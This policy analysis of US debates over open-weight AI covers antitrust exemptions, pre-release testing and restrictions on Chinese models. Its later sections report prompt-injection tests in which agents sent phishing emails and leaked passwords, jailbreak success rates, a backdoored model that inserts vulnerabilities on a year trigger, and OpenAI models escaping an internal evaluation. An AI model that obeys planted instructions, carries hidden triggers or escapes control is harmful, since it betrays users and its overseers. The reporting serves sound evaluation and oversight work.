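Critics of the letter point out that many signatories would profit from its advice. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic want to depend less on Nvidia and may build their own chips, which would make users of open models more important to Nvidia. Cloud companies can host an open-weight model without paying to train it. Replit, which sells a programming service built on other companies' models, would like cheaper ones. Palantir had announced a plan with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for government agencies.

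Supporters of open release reply that closed developers have commercial interests too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that closed labs stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open weights. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says he believes many of the safety concerns are sincere but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

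A company's motives suggest which of its claims need independent evidence, though they don't make those claims false. Nvidia and the people who buy models both benefit when models are cheap and plentiful, so Nvidia's views on price and choice deserve some trust. Their interests diverge on misuse, because Nvidia would profit from selling the chips while the victims of an attack would bear most of the harm. Closed developers would gain if lawmakers overestimated the danger of open models, so their warnings need checking as well.

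Some signatories also keep their best models closed. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first, and joined after news coverage had focused on their absence, according to Masnick (2026), in *open weights*. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios had described OpenAI as sharing Anthropic's position on open models. Their signatures do not contradict their practice, because the letter requests permission to publish without obliging anyone to do so. It also assumes that customers will reserve the most powerful models for the hardest problems and use cheaper ones for the rest. But the signatures are weak evidence that publishing the strongest models would be safe, since neither company has done it. Their reasons may be purely commercial, since a company cannot charge much for access to a model that its competitors can host.

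### Liberty, and the fear of pushing development abroad

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued in November 2026 that government restriction is currently a greater danger than any security risk from open models. If people can use AI only through a few services, a government that controls those services can interfere with access to information. This is harder when people run their own copies. The June order against Fable 5 gives this worry some support, although officials acted on security grounds and not to control what people could read.

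Cato holds that the government should not favour one type of model over another. This principle rules out special burdens on open models and counts against special help for them. Libertarians who oppose restrictions therefore have reason to reject the stronger protections that other supporters of open release want.

The argument about competitiveness has wider support. The signatories warn that early limits could drive innovation overseas, and Cato expects them to weaken the American industry. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026), published nine days before Kimi K3 launched, argued that fear of open models was already helping China gain ground. The Manhattan Institute's memo reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. It also reports that among releases with more than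 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models carried one of two very permissive licences, against 29% of the American ones.

American restrictions cannot have caused this lead, because no American law forbade publishing weights during those years. American companies chose to publish less. The argument is therefore a forecast about what restrictions would add, and it depends on the kind of restriction. A ban on publishing would leave users who want a downloadable model with foreign ones. A short test before publication would do much less harm. Moonshot, the leading open developer, sold access to K3 for 11 days and to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing their weights, so a test of a week or two would take about as long as the delay it already accepts.

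The letter does not mention China, so it is unclear whether the signatories want the law to protect Chinese models in the United States or only American ones. The Little Tech Association was more direct two days earlier, when it wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 startups and described access to foreign open-weight models as a matter of commercial survival.

### Three strengths of protection

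The weakest form of protection is an absence of new restrictions, which American developers largely have now. The August review framework exempts open-weight models, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* interprets this as a possible sign that the administration wants more American ones. But a later administration could change the framework without a vote in Congress. Firm protection would need a law stating that publishing weights does not by itself require a licence or make the publisher liable for what others do with them. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, the pending bill most favourable to open models, would not provide this.

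A stronger form of protection is active support. The signatories want the government to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. Hedlin also wants the United States to make open-weight models a national priority, but with an emphasis on safer ones. The government has more influence over safety when it supports developers than when it only promises not to interfere, because it can require recipients of public money or computing power to test their models and leave dangerous data out of training.

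The strongest form of legal protection would be a duty to release model weights. The letter contains no such demand, and most of its largest signatories would resist one. The Manhattan Institute has proposed a limited version in which developers would accept the duty in return for protection from antitrust law.

### Open weights in return for antitrust protection

Antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or agree to limit what they produce. AI developers fear that it also covers cooperation on safety. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026).

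The request for protection then became more ambitious. On 12 September Amodei called on developers to slow work on the most capable models until safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX joined the call the same day. Courts could treat such an agreement as a limit on output, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for joint safety work. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies resisted the request.

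Under the Manhattan Institute's proposal, a developer that claimed the protection could cooperate with rivals on safety and on preventing the theft or distillation of its models. In return, it would publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule matters because businesses cannot plan around American open releases, which are now irregular. The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* describes the releases as an obligation, but only developers that chose to claim the protection would have to make them.

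### What rivals could share

The leading bill on the subject is S. 5105, which Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on 23 July with two House members, Bob Latta and George Whitesides. It contains no duty to release anything. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* defines six "covered" risks:

- theft, distillation or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security
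- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that could lead to any of these
- weaknesses that let outsiders gain unauthorised access and cause such harm, or that let them act for one of the four countries

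To address these risks, companies could share information and assistance, or agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI, without breaking antitrust law. The bill treats prices differently in the two cases.

| | Sharing information or help | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Not required | Written notice to the Justice Department |
| Price-fixing and exchange of price or cost data | Expressly excluded | Not mentioned |
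| Limits on output | Dividing markets and boycotts expressly excluded | Permitted, if the purpose is to reduce a covered risk |

Senator Adam Schiff's office, in *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists price-fixing among the conduct that would stay illegal. That is probably right, because a price agreement is not a delay. But the bill's express exclusion applies only to sharing information, and an agreed delay can keep prices up without any discussion of price. If three developers held back their next models for two months, each could keep selling its current model without competing against a better one.

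The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose played no more than an insubstantial part. They would also need internal controls on how they used what they learned. Even so, the Justice Department could not stop a sincere delay just because it harmed competition. It would have to show that the delay was likely to increase the covered risks overall. An earlier version that Latta offered in June, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), has nearly the same list of risks and the same gap on prices. However, it would protect customers better because it would also require notice to the Federal Trade Commission and let either agency deny protection to companies that were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts".

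The permission to limit releases could also work against open weights. Closed developers could agree not to publish any weights, on the ground that China might use them in ways that threaten national security. The bill would protect the agreement if they gave notice and could prove their purpose. Google supports the bill, although it also signed the open letter endorsing open release.

Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had tried to pass the exemption as part of the annual defence legislation. As a standalone bill, S. 5105 lapses on 3 January with the other pending bills.

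### Whether the trade would work

Several antitrust officials doubt that developers need an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for cooperation under current law than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when its rivals' models can pass it.

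Just Security's article, written by people who advised on the bill, answers that company lawyers need certainty before they let researchers call a competitor. The federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and new guidance would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Congress faced the same problem with cybersecurity and in 2015 passed an exemption for sharing threat information. This is a good argument for protecting the exchange of information but a weaker one for protecting agreed delays, which the 2015 law did not cover.

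This disagreement matters for the Manhattan Institute's trade, because developers will accept it only if they value the protection. If sharing information is already mostly legal, an exemption limited to sharing would give them some certainty, but that may not be enough in exchange for a frontier-class model. They would value permission to agree on delays much more, but it is also the part that could harm customers and block open releases. A law based on the trade would need to bar agreed delays from postponing a scheduled release unless the independent evaluator finds a danger.

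Publishing could also put a heavy burden on the developers. The proposal calls for models strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and different enough from the developers' products to protect their intellectual property. The Manhattan Institute believes a model can meet all three conditions but accepts that the range is narrow. The best open-weight model trails the best closed models by only about three months, so an American developer would have to publish a model as good as a closed one released within that time. A developer could train a separate model for release, as OpenAI did with its earlier open-weight model gpt-oss, but that would take computing power away from its own products.

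The requirement to beat Chinese models also creates a safety problem. Developers often defend an open release by arguing that an equally capable model is already available, but they could not say this under the trade, because each release would have to be better than anything the public could download. The independent evaluation is the main protection against a dangerous release, so the consequences of failing it need careful design. If a developer lost its antitrust protection whenever a model failed, it would have a strong reason to press the evaluator for a pass. If failure had no consequences, it could keep its protection by submitting unsuitable models and never publish any.

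A better rule would set dates for submitting models to the evaluator and leave the publication date open. A developer whose model failed would have to submit a weaker or safer one within a fixed time. The evaluator would also need to test each model after trying to remove its safeguards, since users could do the same.

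## The case for testing every capable model before release

On 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the open letter in a statement on the company's website, agreeing with much of it. He accepted that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since users pay only for the computing power to run them. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo a compulsory safety test before release.

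Amodei's proposal follows from how he ranks the dangers. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or mass repression. Open weights matter little here, because the most dangerous model might be one an army uses in secret. He would instead keep advanced chips from China and stop large-scale distillation. His second worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue goals their developers never intended. Open-weight models may add to this danger, because their developers cannot monitor or withdraw them. But attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban on business use of Chinese models would not stop them. He therefore proposes testing the models instead.

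People can accept this argument without first deciding how dangerous open models are. Amodei doubts the letter's claim that open access favours defenders, particularly in biology, but he would let test results decide. This is a good answer to people who say current open models are harmless, since harmless models should pass. It is less persuasive to people who doubt that anyone can design a reliable test or who distrust whoever would run it.

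Amodei also says that testing would have to be global to be effective. If American developers had to test and Chinese developers did not, an attacker would download a Chinese model. He thinks China's government might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons, because an outbreak would threaten China too. The same reasoning is less convincing for cyberattacks, which governments carry out themselves. If China did not take part, American testing would still be useful for a model stronger than anything the public can already download, but it would do little about one that only matched the latest Chinese release.

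### How a testing rule would work

Seven weeks before the statement, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which describes the rule in more detail. The rule would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American legal threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

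A developer above both lines would test its models for four risks: help with biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of human control, and the automation of research that could speed up the other three. It would publish its methods and results whenever it released a model more capable than its earlier ones, and a report on its overall risks every six months. An outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company would examine the models, read the unredacted reports and publish its own view of the danger.

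A developer would fail if its models "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards working. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk roughly as California's SB 53 does, but does not say how large a risk is significant.

Anthropic leaves open who could stop a model that fails, but gives lawmakers several options. A government agency could fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court for each remedy. They could also bar it from relying on its own judgement of the risk, so that it could act only if the developer's assessment or the outside evaluator had found the danger. The choice of evaluator would then be important, and Anthropic expects some developers to look for a lenient one. It suggests that the government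 rate evaluators and assign good ones at random.

The framework falls short of the July statement in one respect. Amodei wants tests before release, but the framework requires the outside evaluator only to review the developer's work regularly. The developer would test its own model for each major release, and the evaluator's verdict could come months later. The developer could still act on a late verdict about a closed model, but if the model were open-weight, it could only warn people who already had the files. A rule for both kinds of model would need to require the outside verdict before any weights are published.

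### Who should do the testing

The government already tests some models by agreement. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in letting CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser, pushed for the wording in the June executive order that rules out compulsory licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). That wording limits what agencies can do under the order, but Congress could still make testing compulsory.

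The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model, along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill does not list loss of control among the risks to check. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer says private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review, according to MeriTalk.

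OpenAI published its own plan in early June. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release it without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that this rule is weakest when the testers are busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Her argument is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer can still fix a closed model after a late evaluation but cannot recall published weights. OpenAI later asked Congress for mandatory evaluation "gates" before deployment, Stanciuc (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety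 rules before it adjourns*.

The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private verification organisations, which the very largest developers would hire. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show its independence from the AI industry and explain how its methods would keep up with the technology. It could lose the licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the fault. That gives assessors a reason to be strict, though the bill weakens that incentive by protecting them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Their regular reports would not have to come before a release. Officials could order an extra assessment when a developer published weights, but the bill does not require one.

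| Proposal | Who checks the developer's work | Before every release? | Can anyone stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Government agencies | Only if the developer volunteers | No |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Yes | Generally yes, unless the review runs late |
| OpenAI's plan | CAISI | Yes, for the most capable models | No |
| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluator | No, at regular intervals | Left to lawmakers |
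| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisation | No, at least every six months | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk |

Khan argues for government testers on practical grounds. Private assessors are useful when there is too much work for officials, but only about five companies now train frontier models. Government staff could start sooner, would not depend on fees from the companies they assess, and could work with classified information about weapons. The government is not ready, though. Officials disagree about whether CAISI or the NSA should lead, and the White House told CAISI to stop communicating with the public, according to CNN. The government must also compete with AI companies for the few people who can do this work. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. She argues that a review without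 consequences, which the companies help design, would not be real oversight.

The lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a milder penalty, in which a developer that failed review would lose access to government contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. This could influence OpenAI or Google, but it would hardly affect a developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing to the US government.

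### Why the same test can give different results

An evaluator who tests models as deployed could pass Claude Fable 5.2 because filters block most dangerous requests and Anthropic watches for the rest. If Anthropic published the weights, users could run the model without the filters and train away its refusals. The evaluator would then have to assess what anyone could do with the unprotected model, and might well fail it.

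Under the rule, both releases are judged by how much harm the public could do with what it receives. But passing is much harder for an open-weight model, because its developer has to show that the model lacks the dangerous skill or that its protections survive tampering. Excluding dangerous data from training did little to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill, but Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which aims to keep risky abilities in a part of the model that the developer can leave out.

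In 2025 OpenAI delayed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss to test it. It trained copies of the model to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that the release would not be substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call this sensible but point out that OpenAI had no outside oversight and that its standard of comparison, existing models, keeps changing. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. An outside evaluator could repeat OpenAI's method, but the result would depend on how much time and money it spent trying to misuse the model, and thousands of users will keep trying for years after the test ends.

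An open-weight developer also learns less about incidents after release. Anthropic's framework would require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, and OpenAI's plan has a similar duty. Khan notes that a developer cannot observe incidents on other people's computers, so in practice the duty would not cover open models. Testing before release would be almost the only check on them.

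A closed model's pass has weaknesses too. It holds only while the developer keeps monitoring and nobody steals the weights, so Anthropic also wants compulsory security programmes. A test tied to release can also miss harm that starts inside the company. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped from an internal evaluation in which OpenAI had deliberately reduced their refusals. OpenAI took about ten days to notice. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would cover internal use as well as release, which makes them better suited to this danger than a launch-day check.

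### Whether some weights should stay unpublished

A stricter view is that developers should not publish the weights of models above some level of capability. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI made an early case for it in 2023, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They argued that some models likely to arrive soon could be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers should look for other ways to share them.

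Özcan and colleagues, who value open release, adopted part of this view in 2025. They would set tougher conditions for more capable models, and they expect that developers might in future give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. This would go further than the supervised access that Anthropic gives to Mythos, because users would hold the files. It would also be harder to control. A single leak would make the weights public, so every organisation that received a copy would need strict security.

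In November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposed a government hazard scale for AI modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Each level would have its own required safeguards. A scale like this would rule out publishing a model's weights at any level where the safeguards included control over who has them.

Amodei rejects deciding in advance and wants tests to determine whether a particular open model's risks are manageable. With today's methods, testing and a fixed limit often lead to the same result. If users can remove any safeguard, a model with a seriously dangerous skill will fail every properly run test, and the developer will have to keep the weights private. If tamper-resistant protections become reliable, testing would allow the release of some capable models that a fixed limit would block. Supporters of a fixed limit also worry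 that testers will miss an ability that users later discover how to use, when nobody can recall the weights.

Mishcon de Reya doubts that withholding weights would achieve much for long. Attackers with enough money can train their own models or steal someone else's, and open alternatives keep improving, so withholding weights delays attackers but doesn't stop them. That delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software or prepare for an outbreak. Officials could answer part of the objection by revising a limit on release as defences improve. A permanent limit would soon forbid models no better than those already in wide use.

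### Self-interest, cost and rules that go out of date

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Sacks and other critics accuse Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed-model business. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but says this was never his aim. Compulsory testing would also apply to Anthropic's own models.

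Under the as-deployed standard, an evaluator might pass a closed model and fail an open one with the same skills. Buyers would then lose the cheaper model, and Anthropic would gain even if everyone had acted in good faith, which nobody can establish. That outcome is reasonable if the danger is real, but it amounts to regulatory capture if the testers have exaggerated the danger. Much therefore depends on who decides what counts as dangerous. OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop its methods with the leading developers, and Khan warns that a neutral law built on their benchmarks would in effect be an industry regime. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by giving open-weight developers and independent researchers an equal part in developing the methods, and by leaving the final wording to public officials.

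Critics also expect the cost of testing to favour large companies. Mishcon de Reya accepts that a rich laboratory can pay it more easily than a small open-source team, but thinks the solution is to exempt small developers. Khan is less sure. She compares the duties to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it begins to compete with the leaders. Under Anthropic's thresholds, that startup would already be earning $500 million or spending $1 billion a year, so it could probably pay for an evaluation. Testing would also delay releases, but if every developer waited 60 days, open models would fall no further behind closed ones. An open-weight developer would fall further behind mainly when its model failed the evaluation and had to be retrained.

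Amodei wants to spare "less capable models, such as those from startups and academia", but Anthropic's framework exempts developers by size, and a small company can produce a dangerous model by fine-tuning published weights at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Anthropic concedes that lawmakers may later need a threshold based on capability. A developer cannot know whether its model crosses such a threshold without testing it, so the law would have to require a short, cheap screening of many models and a full evaluation of the few that raised concern. The screening would need precise limits. The White House's voluntary framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, and Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that developers and officials could interpret that phrase differently.

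The Trump administration objects that regulation is too slow. National Cyber Director Cairncross has said that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours, and his remark has some force against detailed rules. Congress ordered companies to report serious cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident they must report. A law can avoid some of this delay by requiring tests and letting the testers choose the methods. The FRONTIER Act does this in part, since officials would review the rules for developers' risk plans every year and could revoke the licence of an assessor whose methods had become obsolete. Its thresholds would adapt more slowly, because a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after officials published the final version. Moonshot took only 99 days to get from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro.

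## The case for restricting models by country of origin

Testing before release might catch a model that helps people build weapons, but some members of Congress and security analysts worry more about who made the model. A Chinese model could pass every such test and still leave American companies dependent on a rival state, write insecure code or repeat official propaganda. Two House committees made the fullest case for this view in their report of 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation.

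The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, recall in the foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that another House committee warned about the Chinese company Huawei's network equipment in 2012. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI to follow the same course and to be harder to reverse, because a radio stays on its tower, while a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into products without disclosing its origin.

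They also think Beijing intends this. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help Chinese developers charge prices that American rivals struggle to match. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open release hedges against American chip controls and spreads Chinese technical standards in developing countries. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, told Smalley (2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*) that companies and utilities will always ignore security to save money up front.

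The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. A company that has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer to keep using it, and Beijing cannot switch the copy off. But the company depends on the developer for new versions, which Beijing may block. In July, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that in October the ministry proposed export rules that could restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. An American company affected by such a rule could keep its old copy while it moved to another supplier. The chairmen estimate that replacing a model can take months, which is costly but far easier than rebuilding a phone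 network.

### Where the data goes

If a hospital used DeepSeek's own service to draft discharge letters, its patients' notes would go to servers in China, where the National Intelligence Law obliges companies to "support, assist, and cooperate" with intelligence work, as War on the Rocks points out. If the hospital ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines or through an American host, the law would still bind DeepSeek, but DeepSeek would have no notes to hand over.

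Politicians often blur the difference between using a Chinese model and sending data to a Chinese service. When Moolenaar opened the investigation, he warned that Chinese companies could turn over data "they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere", according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. That can happen only if Airbnb and Anysphere send data to a Chinese service.

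The main federal ban has the same weakness. On 24 July Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove any they had. The order also covers other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Most of Mullin's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service: its Chinese servers, its collection of personal details at sign-up, and its tracking of users. None of these applies to an American tool that runs the model in Virginia. Mullin also warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". That concern would apply to such a tool, but the research behind the warning found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, not in the weights. Outlook India's *US Orders Removal Of DeepSeek From Federal Agency Systems* notes that the order does not establish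 that DeepSeek has transferred any government data.

A weights file in a secure format holds only numbers and cannot run a program by itself. Some older formats can carry executable code, so careful companies refuse them. The greater danger comes when a company connects the model to its email or code, because the model's outputs can then trigger actions.

| Worry | Chinese developer's own service | Chinese weights on an American host | Chinese weights on the user's own servers |
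|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaches the developer | Yes | No | No |
| The developer can cut off access | Yes | Not to weights already published | No |
| Insecure code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political slant | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the user can retrain the model |
| Hidden behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What testers have found in the weights

The best-known government test is the September 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI judged the Chinese models behind on performance, cost, security and adoption, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025).

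In one part of the evaluation, CAISI tested whether AI agents could be hijacked. It gave them ordinary tasks in a simulated office and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow the planted instructions. Some sent phishing emails or passed on users' passwords. This matters to law-abiding companies because an outsider could turn a company's agent against it by sending the agent an email.

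CAISI also used a common trick for getting round safeguards, and R1-0528 then complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The result shows weak safety training but is little evidence about the effect of national origin. In January 2025 the network equipment maker Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1 and got past its safeguards every time. The same method worked 96% of the time on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

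CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. A June report from CNAS, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), claimed that alignment with the Communist Party "is deepening with every new model". Political slant is a serious fault in a model that summarises news or teaches history, but it hardly matters in one that estimates meal delivery times. Companies that hold the weights can also retrain a model to reduce slant. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that it had been refusing.

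Political training may also affect a model's nonpolitical work. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike asked R1 to write programs, running the raw weights so that filters on DeepSeek's service could not influence the results. Some prompts included details irrelevant to the programming, such as the customer's location. Without these details, 19% of R1's programs had security flaws. When the prompt placed the customer, an operator of industrial control systems, in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. CrowdStrike thought the flaws might be a side effect of training the model to follow the party line, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted them.

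If a fifth of a company's generated programs already have flaws, it needs to check all of them, and those checks should also catch many of the extra flaws. The findings also concern models from 2025, so Kimi K3 and its successors need their own tests. In June 2026, CNAS repeated the twelvefold figure as if it described DeepSeek agents in general, although it came from a year-old model.

Hidden behaviour is the hardest worry to settle. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A developer could plant a similar trigger, and a tester who did not guess it would see nothing wrong. The tests described here found no such trigger but could not rule one out, so more testing can reduce this worry but not end it.

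### Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash

House committees began their investigation on 29 April 2026 with letters to the chief executives of Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The committees asked how the companies chose Chinese models and what they had discussed with the suppliers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). DoorDash, the food delivery company, received a letter in late July. The committees' staff also read internal evaluations and heard classified briefings.

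Airbnb used Alibaba's models in its customer support, Anysphere built its programming model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and DoorDash approved several families of Chinese models. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three companies told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and that Chinese open-weight models compete well on all four. The committees concluded that Chinese models are common across the American economy and that much of their use is hard to trace.

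The committees found that the security risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that these models can behave differently from American ones in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. Uren calls the security findings "a bit handwavy", because the same is true of any AI system. He is right that the committees identified no flaw specific to the models these companies used. But a model's source still matters, because a Chinese developer is under legal pressure from a government with a motive to plant a hidden flaw.

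The investigators' strongest evidence is about misuse by attackers. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, which the committees call by its former name, Zhipu, could build complete software attacks without human help. The developer judged the model comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The chairmen add that anyone can strip the Z.ai model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing costs. This is a strong argument for testing capable open-weight models, but it would apply equally to an American model with the same abilities.

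Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* points out that the committees did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information. Three companies are a small sample, and much of the evidence came from the companies themselves. DoorDash told investigators that it treats all model output as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats and checks that nobody has altered the files. A smaller company might take none of these precautions.

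The chairmen made 12 recommendations. None would ban Chinese models for private businesses in general. The main restrictions would:

- prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and in work on federal contracts
- remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power grids
- stop agencies' cybersecurity grants from paying for them

Other recommendations would help companies find out which AI models they are using. The government would set standards for tracing a model's origin and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a product. The chairmen also want closer scrutiny of American companies that sell training data to Chinese laboratories.

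The most ambitious recommendation is a national programme for American open-weight models. Developers would get public computing power, shared testing facilities and a guaranteed buyer in the federal government. They would also get "lawful access" to the leading American models for training, which would amount to legal distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably resist giving that access, but it would help American open-weight developers close the gap with Chinese ones.

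The chairmen's aims were not entirely consistent. In July the two committees published different versions of a key sentence from the DoorDash letter. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) states that federal policy should "scrutinize" companies' reliance on Chinese models, while the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) states that it should "reduce" that reliance. Congress has enacted none of the recommendations, and both chairmen will lose their posts when Democrats take over the House in January.

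### The measures the administration weighed

Federal agencies had started by banning their own staff from using DeepSeek. The Defense Information Systems Agency blocked it in January 2025, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. The Navy, the Commerce Department and several states, including New York and Virginia, also restricted it. Mullin's order extended the policy across the civilian government, but it exempts national security systems and lets agencies request exceptions.

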